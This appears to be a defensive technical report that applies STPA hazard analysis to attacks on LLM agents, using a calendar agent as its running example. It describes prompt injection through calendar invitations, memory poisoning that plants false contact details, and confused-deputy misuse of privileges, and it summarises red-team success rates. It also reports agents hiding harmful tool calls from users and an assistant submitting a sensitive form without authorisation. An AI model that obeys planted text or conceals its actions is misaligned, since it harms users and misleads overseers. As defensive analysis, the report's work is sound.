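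Evidence from other fields is limited. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compares four methods against a benchmark analysis. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst applied each method, so the differences may reflect the analysts rather than the methods. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that some methods used in healthcare have shown low reliability.

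There is no figure for agreement between reviewers on agentic threats. A second reviewer checked all 487 records in the registry by Kumar and colleagues but could see the first reviewer's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to present the check as a measure of agreement.

Analysts could easily disagree about the 12 cells. T4 (Resource Overload) appears in the table only where the agent leaves something undone, but another analyst could argue that an overloaded agent is also slow, and attach T4 to the outdated list of attendees.

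A team can measure such differences by having two people attach the entries separately, then dividing the number of links both recorded by the number at least one of them recorded. Simple percentage agreement would be misleading here. With 12 entries and 12 cells, there are 144 possible links, and the worked example uses 35 of them, including those for T6 and T17. A colleague who attached nothing would still agree with the table on the 109 absent links, or 76 per cent, but would score zero on the first measure.

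Where the two analysts differ, their written scenarios show why. The developer can settle disagreements about the agent's design, such as whether an invitation can reach the notes. If the analysts disagree about what an entry means, they need to agree on a definition before they compare any more links.

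## Tool misuse: permitted calls that are unsafe in context

T2, Tool Misuse, needs more care in a mapping than most entries because it covers both a cause and an action. OWASP applies it when attackers use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools within its permissions. The inputs are in the right format, and the tool works as designed. The matching entry in OWASP's Top 10 for agents is ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation.

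### Tool misuse and its neighbours

In goal manipulation (T6), the attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, which need not involve a tool. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker traps an agent in endless self-analysis that keeps it from acting. By contrast, an agent tricked into booking too many seats may still be trying to serve its customer. Tool misuse and goal manipulation overlap because OWASP lists "agent hijacking", in which an agent reads manipulated data and then acts on it, under both. An analyst can avoid counting these cases twice by recording the planted goal as the cause and the tool call as the action.

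Code execution (T11) is harder to separate from tool misuse (T2). In one of OWASP's T2 scenarios, an agent runs a malicious command through a shell, which would fit T11 just as well. In one of the T11 scenarios, an email agent leaks messages after ambiguous instructions, which looks like tool misuse. A practical test is whether the developer could have described in advance everything the tool can do. That is possible for `send_email`, but a shell can run whatever program the attacker writes, so shell misuse belongs under T11.

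Ordinary model error differs from tool misuse only in its cause, so T2 does not cover the accidental email to Bob about the medical appointment.

### Valid calls and unsafe contexts

T2 closely matches the concept of an unsafe control action, because in both cases one cannot tell from the call alone whether it is safe. The table contains rewritten versions of two OWASP scenarios and a new one for the calendar agent. In all three, it is unsafe for the controller to give the action.

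| Controller | Action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Reserves 500 seats | The customer has asked for one | The booking system holds seats that no customer wants |
| Customer service agent | Emails customer records | The recipient is not entitled to see them | Unauthorized people can read customer records |
| Calendar agent | Moves the meeting with Bob to three o'clock | The user has not agreed to the new time, and Bob expects the old one | The calendar no longer matches what the attendees know (H-2) |

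The table leaves out the attacker in OWASP's versions, who belongs in the loss scenario.

Each call would be safe in a different context. A school might want 500 seats, an account manager might need the records, and the user might have just approved three o'clock.

A program can easily check some contexts. The booking system could use a page that the model doesn't control to show the customer the number of seats, and reject any call with a different number. A fixed limit of ten seats would be simpler, but it would block the school's booking and still allow nine unwanted seats.

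OWASP's definition of T2 concerns calls that an agent makes, whereas STPA also covers calls that it fails to make. One attack can cause both. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant takes an unsafe action by marking the email as read, and fails to take a safe one by not warning the user. An analyst who looked only at the agent's calls would find the unsafe action but probably overlook the missing warning, which is the more direct reason the user misses the deadline.

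### Chains of calls

The leak of customer records takes two calls that the agent makes routinely, one to look up records and one to send an email. Looking up a record discloses nothing to outsiders, and neither does sending an email without private data. The leak occurs when the agent emails outsiders the records it has just looked up.

Suppose a reviewer examines the calendar agent one tool at a time. The reviewer passes `list_events` because it cannot change or send anything, and `send_email` because the user sends email every day without trouble. Both judgements are reasonable for the tools in isolation, but the reviewer has not assessed what the agent can do with them together. OWASP warns that agents can get around security controls by combining tools, even when every tool enforces its own restrictions.

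Attackers have reason to look for such combinations. MITRE notes in its entry on tool definitions (AML.T0084.001) that an adversary who learns which tools an agent has may discover both useful data sources and ways to get data out. An analyst can do the same by listing the places where private data enters the context and the tools that can write to places outsiders will read. In the calendar agent, private data enters through `list_events` and the stored notes and can leave through `send_email` and `update_event`, which gives four routes to examine. Listing routes is much less work than listing sequences, since an agent with 20 tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three calls.

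ATLAS also has an entry named Call Chains (AML.T0084.003), but it belongs with code execution because it concerns paths through a program's code that end in a function for running commands.

An analyst using an STPA table can also miss a chain of tool calls, because the table has separate rows for each tool. The context for each call has to include what the agent has already read. For example, the analyst has a reason to check whether an email contains private information if the entry is "the agent sends an email after reading private events" rather than just "the agent sends an email".

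After the analyst finds a dangerous chain, the developer can restrict either the sequence of calls or the flow of data. A sequence rule that forbids `send_email` after `list_events` is easy to enforce because the policy check needs only a list of earlier calls. The rule prevents H-1, but it also blocks most notifications, which causes H-2.

A data-flow rule such as Doshi and colleagues' SPEC1, which blocks only emails that disclose private details, is closer to what the user wants but harder to enforce. After the model has read a title, any sentence it writes may draw on that title, and a search for copied text won't find a paraphrase. To catch every disclosure, a program would have to treat everything the model writes as private, and the data-flow rule would then block as much as the sequence rule.

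The developer could avoid this by having the model choose only the event and the new time, while an ordinary program fills in a standard notification from that event's own details. The agent could then no longer negotiate in its own words, and Bob would still learn that the user is busy at noon, which is hard to avoid in any message about the change.

Either kind of rule also has to cover long-term memory. Otherwise, the agent could save a private title in one session and send it in another. Neither kind would catch the 500-seat error, which is a wrong number in a single call.

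### How often attackers succeed

The largest body of evidence comes from public competitions in which people try to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. An attempt counted as a success if it caused a specified policy violation, such as disclosing another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model committed every kind of violation tested.

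*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports attack success rates for prohibited actions, the category closest to tool misuse. Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded in 36.8 per cent of sessions, and instructions typed into the chat succeeded in 4.2 per cent. These per-session rates are not comparable with rates per attempt, and the models tested are now old. The difference between the two rates is still relevant to the calendar agent, whose main exposure is to text in other people's invitations.

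Dziemian and colleagues report a later competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models with hidden instructions. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82 per cent), followed by agents that operated a graphical interface (3.13 per cent) and coding agents (2.51 per cent).

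In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if a program confirmed that the agent had made the harmful call and a language model judged that the agent's final answer concealed it. The second condition makes the published rates too low for a hazard analyst, because a harmful call can lead to a hazard whether or not the agent discloses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the harmful call in about 16 per cent of attempts and was judged to have concealed it in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the published 8.5 per cent. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 made the harmful call in roughly 2 per cent of attempts, four times its published rate.

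Other features of the design raise the rates. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which call they had to trigger, whereas a stranger who sends an invitation has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world. An attacker who can adapt over several turns might do better.

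The harmful calls also resembled the agents' normal work. An assistant that sorts email routinely marks messages as read, so a filter that blocks only calls unrelated to the task would let that attack through.

Newer models vary even more. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2 per cent chance of success in one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, according to Anthropic's figures, which Schneier quotes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). On the same benchmark, the chance of success within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark, also from Gray Swan, had 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those for Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

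Gray Swan has since published its own results for many developers' models in a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives attack success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The operator's choice of model for the calendar agent could therefore change the attack success rate by a factor of about 40.

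Small differences between models are less reliable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests with hidden instructions, Sol was the most vulnerable of the three GPT-5.6 models, at 3.77 per cent. In the figures Schneier quotes, Sol was the least vulnerable of the three. Operators choosing between similar models should test them on the agent's own tasks.

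### Repeated attempts and outside safeguards

The success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark. The last column of the table shows the results expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

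| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate climbs steeply but stays well below the calculated one, probably because 4.7 per cent is an average over easy cases, where attacks succeed quickly, and hard cases, where they almost never succeed. An analyst therefore can't calculate the risk from 100 malicious invitations using the rate for one.

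Safeguards outside the model can reduce attack success rates further. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser, 3.7 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded in 129 scenarios with additional safeguards. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero successes in 129 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent. The benefit of safeguards also depends on the model and the setting. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that safeguards for the earlier Opus 4.8 cut single-attempt success in a coding environment from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent.

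A large number of test attacks doesn't guarantee good coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model to resist attacks found by two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, failing in up to 19 of 40 tasks compared with 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of the same few tricks in different words. The test was small, but the pattern held in three of the four setups.

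The experiment also showed that a defence can create a hazard. The detector PromptGuard discards any document it flags. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more than the researchers' own method, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time. Discarding a flagged invitation before the calendar agent read it would protect the user from the planted instruction, but the agent might never notice a conflict with that event, and the user could miss a meeting.

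### The same call by attack and by mistake

Suppose the calendar agent sends Bob two identical emails that include the title of the user's medical appointment. It sends the first after reading an invitation with a hidden instruction to explain every change in full. It sends the second without any such instruction, and the model includes the title as a polite explanation.

From the call onwards, the hazard analysis does not need to distinguish the two cases. Both have the same unsafe control action, hazard (H-1) and loss (L-1), and the same policy check would stop the email.

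An analyst can record an unsafe call without classifying it as an attack or an error, which is useful because the cause is sometimes unclear. For example, a real colleague might write "please send me your plans for the week" in an invitation, meaning it for the user, and the agent might obey. This call is hard to classify because the colleague is not an attacker, but the agent has still treated outside text as a command.

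The causes need separate loss scenarios, partly because their likelihoods must be estimated differently. Suppose the agent discloses a private title in 0.2 per cent of ordinary conflicts and follows 0.2 per cent of planted instructions. A user with 200 conflicts a year can expect an accidental disclosure about once every two and a half years. Calculating a yearly figure for attacks requires an estimate of how many malicious invitations will arrive. An attacker who fails can also adapt to the agent's defences by rewording the invitation and trying again.

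There is little evidence on how the two rates compare. The competitions measured attacks, and published accounts of errors are mostly individual cases, which don't show how often an agent makes such mistakes. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic believes the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. A team can estimate its own agent's error rate by running many ordinary tasks and checking every call.

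Attacks also spread more easily than errors. Dziemian and colleagues found an attack template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against nine models. Someone who finds an invitation that works on one calendar agent can send it to thousands of users. Errors can also be widespread, because those users may all depend on the same model and an update could introduce the same fault in every agent, but nobody is choosing the victims or the most damaging recipient.

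The cause also matters when the team chooses controls. A filter for planted instructions would not prevent the polite explanation to Bob. Marking events as private may help the model avoid that mistake, but an attacker can tell it to ignore the marking. A reviewing model has a similar weakness. If it catches 99 per cent of accidental disclosures, the remaining 1 per cent may be tolerable, but an attacker can search for wording that it misses.

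A confirmation request should show the user the recipients and full text taken directly from the pending call, not the agent's summary. If the agent has simply made a mistake, it will probably describe the email accurately, and an attentive user may notice the private title. If the agent is under attack, its description may also be false. In the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, most attacks failed, but when an agent did make the harmful call, it often gave the user an answer that concealed it.

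How much effort the team should spend on separating the causes depends on whether a program can recognise the unsafe action. A program can compare an email's recipients with a list of attendees, so for H-1 a rule applied at the point of the call provides most of the protection, whatever the cause. No simple rule can identify which unread email contains the deadline that matters. When a program can't recognise the unsafe action, the team has to reduce the causes, which means testing the agent against planted instructions and, separately, measuring how often it overlooks an important email when nobody is attacking it.

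## Memory poisoning: when the agent's beliefs are corrupted

A planted instruction usually has no effect after the session ends, but if the agent saves it, it can cause unsafe actions for months, and each may look correct to the agent. OWASP calls this memory poisoning and lists it as T1 and, in the Top 10, as ASI06. The closest entry in ATLAS is AML.T0080. All three cover content that an attacker gets into an agent's memory or context to influence its later actions.

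### What counts as memory poisoning

Memory poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so the operator can remove it by deleting the right entries, whereas poisoned training data changes the model itself before the agent starts work. Memory poisoning also differs from poisoning a document store, which holds reference material, such as company policies, that the agent searches but doesn't write. This distinction is less sharp, because many agents keep their memory in the same kind of database and search it the same way.

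An ordinary injected prompt works only while it is in the context, so the attacker has to inject it again each time. A poisoned memory needs only one successful write, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out. That write often results from prompt injection, in which case the analyst should record the injection as the way in and the stored note as the reason the effect lasts.

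T1 covers three kinds of memory:

- *Short-term memory* is the context of the current session. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker spreads an attempt to gain administrator rights over several sessions, so the agent never has enough of it in view to recognise it. Nothing false is stored here, but the agent's picture is incomplete.
- *Long-term memory* can hold facts, records of past tasks and reusable procedures, often called skills. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks on session context, memory and skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall.
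- *Shared memory* serves several users or agents. OWASP's example is a false refund policy that one attacker plants and other customer service agents then apply.

The analyst also needs to know what causes the program to save something. Dash and colleagues identify four triggers: an explicit instruction to remember, a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant, a summary made when the context fills up, and the conversion of a finished task into a skill. The calendar agent has a standing policy of saving the user's preferences, but the model can't reliably distinguish the user's words from other text.

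### From a false memory to an unsafe action

Saving a false note corrupts the agent's process model. The unsafe control action, such as disclosing information or moving a meeting, comes later, when the agent relies on the note.

In OWASP's travel-booking scenario, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until it remembers chartered flights as free. The agent then books them without the usual payment check, which would be the right thing to do if the flights really were free.

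The calendar case adapts an attack from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026). An attacker sends an invitation whose description mentions that Bob has a new email address. The agent reads the description through `list_events` and saves the address. Three weeks later, the user moves a meeting with Bob, and the agent sends the notification to the attacker.

| | Travel agent | Calendar agent |
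|---|---|---|
| False memory | Chartered flights are free | Bob has a new email address |
| Actual state | The flight has a price | Bob's address has not changed |
| Unsafe control action | The agent confirms the flight without taking the payment due | The agent emails the meeting's details to someone who is not attending |
| Hazard | The company has to provide a flight that nobody has paid for | An outsider can read private event details (H-1), and Bob still expects the old time (H-2) |
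| Loss | Money | Disclosure (L-1) and a missed meeting (L-2) |

The user asked the agent to tell Bob, and according to its notes, it did. A second model reviewing the call will probably approve it too if it reads the same notes. A useful check therefore has to use information from outside the agent's memory, such as the calendar's attendee list or the travel company's price list.

Agents rarely make such checks on their own. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents with risks already planted in their memory and found that many appeared to trust whatever they retrieved.

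### How well the attacks work

Early experiments used conditions that favoured the attacker. AgentPoison, from 2024, required the attacker to have direct write access to the agent's memory or knowledge base. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, which needed only ordinary queries. It reported that over 95 per cent of the injections succeeded and that over 70 per cent of the attacks worked on most datasets, but the agents had little or nothing else in memory.

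*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha et al., 2026) repeats MINJA under more realistic conditions. The agent retrieves hospital records, and all the staff share its memory. The attacker tries to plant a false memory that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number, so that a doctor who asks about the first patient gets the second patient's records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent against Llama 3.1. When the memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to about 7 per cent and zero, respectively. The test covered only one pair of patients, and the agent chose which memories to retrieve by comparing spelling, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems.

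Torres and colleagues found that existing memories gave much less protection. They tested five memory designs with four models, after each agent had processed a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events. The attacks arrived by email or calendar invitation. About 98 per cent of the payloads reached memory, and on average they later changed the agent's behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. Standard prompt injection failed almost every time against most of the same agents. The result may differ from Sunil and colleagues' because an "updated" address gives the agent a reason to ignore the old one, whereas a false entry about a patient conflicts with the correct entries.

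The design of the memory also matters. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model for both. The payload reached OpenClaw's memory in 34 per cent of cases and HERMES's in 67 per cent. Once there, it affected a later session 17 per cent of the time for OpenClaw and 65 per cent for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

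*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that alters one tool result, after which the agent continues with ordinary tasks for up to 60 sessions. When the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks. With the same memory system, however, it affected at least one later task in 45 per cent of runs. The second figure is more informative about the risk for an agent that works every day.

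All these rates come from simulated tasks. None of the experiments included the models with the lowest attack rates in Gray Swan's tests, such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so an agent built on one of those may do better.

### Memory manipulation in live use

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying to plant memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that attempted this. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

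All the companies were legitimate businesses seeking promotion. Some prompts concerned health or finance, where biased advice could do serious harm. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions weeks after clicking such a button. The researchers counted attempts, which Microsoft says varied in effect between assistants and over time.

Microsoft classifies the technique as AML.T0080.000, the memory variant of context poisoning. MITRE last edited its entry for that variant in May, three months after Microsoft's report, but its July 2026 file still grades the variant "Demonstrated", the grade below "Realized". MITRE may have wanted proof that an attempt had changed an assistant's advice, or it may not have reviewed the grade. Either way, analysts should not take "Demonstrated" to mean that nobody is trying the technique on real users.

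Defences that treat the user's words as trusted are also weak against the buttons. The prompt arrives in the user's session because the user clicked a link, so the program may record it as the user's instruction.

### Delay, persistence and spread

The delay between planting poisoned content and the agent acting on it affects how a team tests the agent. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for payloads that a second model had refined for each memory system. The last column shows the share of poisoned retrievals that included at least one poisoned entry written or altered after the original attack.

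| Memory system | Attack worked in the planting session | Attack worked in at least one later session | Retrievals that included later copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 37% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 46% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 52% |

The third column is higher partly because most runs had several later sessions in which the attack could work. Still, a team that tested Graphiti for one session would see a 4 per cent attack rate and might conclude that the agent was safe. Tests need to continue into later sessions, with ordinary requests that give the agent a reason to use the planted memory.

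Delay can also defeat rules that block a tool only in the turn when the agent reads untrusted text. If the agent reads the false address from its own notes three weeks later, such a rule applies only if the program has recorded the note's source.

Because a corrupted memory persists, it can cause the same mistake many times. For a user with 200 scheduling conflicts a year, a general instruction such as "copy this address on every change" could affect about 50 in three months. The effect often fades as other memories accumulate, but not always. Yang and colleagues found that the attack still affected about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later in Letta, which keeps a core memory permanently in the context. That effect disappeared when Letta's memory already held a long history before the attack.

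Poison can spread to other users through shared memory, as in the hospital example, but separate memories don't rule it out. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that pass between assistants with private memories through the documents their users share. The calendar agent could spread such an attack by copying a planted instruction into a meeting's description, where a colleague's agent might read and save it. Analysts should therefore treat a shared event as a path from one agent's memory to another's.

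Restricting who can read a shared memory addresses only part of the problem. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a store that keeps agents from reading memories without permission. According to the paper, however, a malicious agent can still corrupt what another agent believes about a user.

### Finding the false memory

After any unsafe call, the team has to undo the effects. If memory poisoning caused the call, the team should first find and remove the poisoned memory. Otherwise, if the user discovers that Bob never heard about the new time and asks the agent to tell him again, the agent will send that message to the attacker too.

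Deleting the original note may not be enough, because each time the agent acts on a false memory, it may save a record of what it did, which can repeat the falsehood. In the table above, between 37 and 63 per cent of poisoned retrievals included such later entries. The calendar agent might have saved "Bob notified at his new address" after the first email, and a search for the stranger's invitation would not find that entry.

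Sometimes no single memory entry is false. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that uses several tasks, each of which leaves a harmless entry, but the agent acts harmfully when it combines them. A reviewer who reads the entries one at a time would see no reason to delete any of them.

OWASP recommends taking snapshots of memory so that the operator can roll it back. Rolling back removes the false note and its copies if the snapshot predates the attack, but it also removes everything genuine that the agent has learned since. The team needs to know when the false note arrived to choose the right snapshot, so the program should store a date and a source with every entry. The team can then list the actions the agent took after that date and decide which to correct.

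### What the defences catch

Filters for prompt injection look for text that resembles a command, so they can miss a false memory phrased as a fact. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to screen their payloads for injection, it caught 85 per cent of those phrased as orders but only 6 per cent of those phrased as polite requests or false facts. In tests by Dash and colleagues, the best of four filters caught 84 per cent of the overt attacks and 43 per cent of the disguised ones.

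Torres and colleagues therefore propose a defence that decides what the agent may save. The middle of its three policies has a language model score each candidate memory, then calculates a vulnerability:

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

"Type" is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0.1 for contact information. "Origin" is 1.0 for a statement by the user and 0.2 for an email or invitation from an untrusted sender. The program rejects anything with a vulnerability of 0.6 or more. An instruction from an untrusted sender scores 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the program rejects it. Bob's false address scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 and passes. A separate usefulness test could still exclude the address, but not if the model rates it as essential, even if the model also considers it unreliable.

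The strictest policy also considers whether a memory could redirect communications, which covers the false address. It reduced the share of attacks that reached memory to an average of 15 per cent with three of the models, but 77 per cent reached memory with Llama. Adding a second screen when the agent retrieves a memory brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12 per cent, or 20 per cent for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

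Strict limits on what an agent remembers make it less useful. Sunil and colleagues also scored memories for trust and found that a badly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or missed subtle attacks. A calendar agent that saves nothing can't be poisoned between sessions, but it will ask the user the same questions every week.

### A wrong rule taught in good faith

Suppose the user tells the agent, "Bob never minds if you move our meetings." The user believes this, but Bob now picks up his children at four on Thursdays. The agent saves the rule, moves a meeting to Thursday at four without asking Bob, and he misses it. An attacker who planted the same rule could cause the same false belief, unsafe action, hazard (H-2) and loss (L-2).

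No catalogue entry covers this case. T1 and AML.T0080 require an attacker. T5 is the closest, but it concerns false information the model generates, and here the user supplied it. The scenario still belongs in the mapping, with "none" in the entries column.

Defences that judge a memory by its source offer no protection either. In the formula above, a statement by the user has an origin of 1.0, so its vulnerability is always zero. That is reasonable for "no meetings before ten", because the user is the authority on their own preferences. But the rule about Bob is a claim about someone else, which the user can get wrong.

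Shared memory can also cause errors without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents that store several users' credentials together and sometimes act in the wrong user's account. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official success test while using another user's token. This happened mainly when the current user had no credential for an application and the memory contained someone else's, worded as if it were the current user's own. Labelling each credential with its owner would therefore address a cause that a filter for malicious text would miss.

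For the calendar agent, the developer can have the program record whom each note is about and when the user last confirmed it. Before moving a meeting based on a note about Bob, the agent could ask the user to check with him, at least if the note is several months old. This would catch planted rules as well as honest mistakes, but it would also bring back some of the questions that the memory was meant to make unnecessary.

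## Privilege compromise and the confused deputy

A planted instruction or a false note can do harm only if the agent has the authority to act on it. A program is a *confused deputy* when it uses its own authority for someone who is not entitled to that authority. The standard example, a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records, is several decades older than language models.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

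Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It happened in five steps:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's staff changed the compiler so that it also recorded which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to a file in SYSX.
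3. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
4. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed it, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

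Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm. He considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. It couldn't refuse to write files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access to it. A rule for the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until the staff granted the licence.

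Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging output and its own licence for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two. With the user's authority selected, the request to overwrite the billing file would have failed. However, some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority didn't concern files.

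Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing a file name. Users without a capability for the billing file could not pass one on, so knowing its name would no longer help them.

The calendar agent has a similar problem. It reads text from its user and from strangers, and it sends the mail service the same access token regardless of whose text led to the call.

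### Three problems under the same headings

OWASP's T3 (Privilege Compromise) often involves roles that an agent inherits or takes on while it runs. T9 (Identity Spoofing and Impersonation) includes the theft of an agent's own long-term identity, which lets the attacker bypass the conversation with the agent and any safeguards there. ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse) combines much of both. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI03 as agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials or access, which can include accidents.

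These entries mix three problems that need different controls: gaining new authority, misusing authority already held, and acting under another's name. A single entry, T3, has a scenario for each. In the first, an agent acquires an administrator's role. In the second, an attacker uses an agent's existing access to several company systems. In the third, an attacker creates a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials.

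T9 also mixes different kinds of attack. In one scenario, an attacker uses injected text to trick an agent into sending malicious emails on a user's behalf. The agent already had permission to send that user's email, so stronger authentication would not help. In another, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to impersonate the agent. The operator can end this attack by revoking the token, but that would not address the injected text in the first scenario.

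PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary, lists five patterns. A manager agent may hand a worker all of its access, which gives the worker new authority. A low-privilege agent may relay a plausible instruction to a more powerful one, which then misuses authority it already had. An attacker may register a fake agent with a name such as "Admin Helper". An agent may keep credentials that are misused in a later session. Finally, a permission that was valid at the start of a task may no longer be valid when the agent acts. For example, the calendar agent might draft a notification while Bob is still an attendee and send it after the user has removed him from the meeting.

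### A deputy with no extra privileges

According to OWASP, a confused deputy arises when an agent has higher privileges than its user and someone tricks it into taking unauthorized actions on the user's behalf. In OWASP's example, an agent that can query a database doesn't properly check the user's credentials, so an attacker gets it to run queries that the attacker could not run directly.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses a similar idea formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a party and a resource which that party may access. An agent that accesses a resource is a confused deputy when

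(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does, and it answers. The Tymshare compiler also fits this definition, with the billing file as the resource.

The calendar agent is a harder case. Suppose its token gives it exactly the user's rights, and it obeys a stranger's malicious invitation and emails them the week's events. The user is allowed to read those events and to email anyone, so the first condition fails and the agent is not a confused deputy by either definition. Yet the stranger has used it to obtain information they had no right to see.

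The definition matters in practice because OWASP recommends checking whether the user who submits a prompt has permission for the requested action. Here the user has that permission, so the check would let the email through.

A small change to the formula covers the case. The analyst compares the agent with the *instigator*, the person whose words led to the action:

(instigator, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

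In the salary example, the user is the instigator, so the result is the same as before. In the calendar example, the stranger is the instigator. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) also defines the problem broadly, as someone inducing an agent to use the user's authority for another party or purpose.

The broader definition faces two reasonable objections. It makes most successful indirect prompt injections confused deputy attacks, so it overlaps with T2 and T6. It also departs from Hardy's diagnosis, since his compiler had two sources of authority and the calendar agent has only its user's. A team can therefore keep the narrow definition as a label, as long as it doesn't treat the matching remedy, reducing an agent's rights to those of its user, as complete. That remedy would stop the salary query but not the malicious invitation. OWASP partly recognises this, because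 it also attributes the problem to agents' inability to distinguish legitimate requests from injected instructions.

### Whose authority and whose request

An analyst can write each of these cases in a hazard analysis as "the agent does X with A's authority at B's instigation". The table applies this form to the three scenarios under T3, with some details added.

| OWASP scenario | Problem | Unsafe control action |
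|---|---|---|
| Temporary administrator role | Gaining new authority | The agent activates an administrator role with its own authority at an attacker's instigation |
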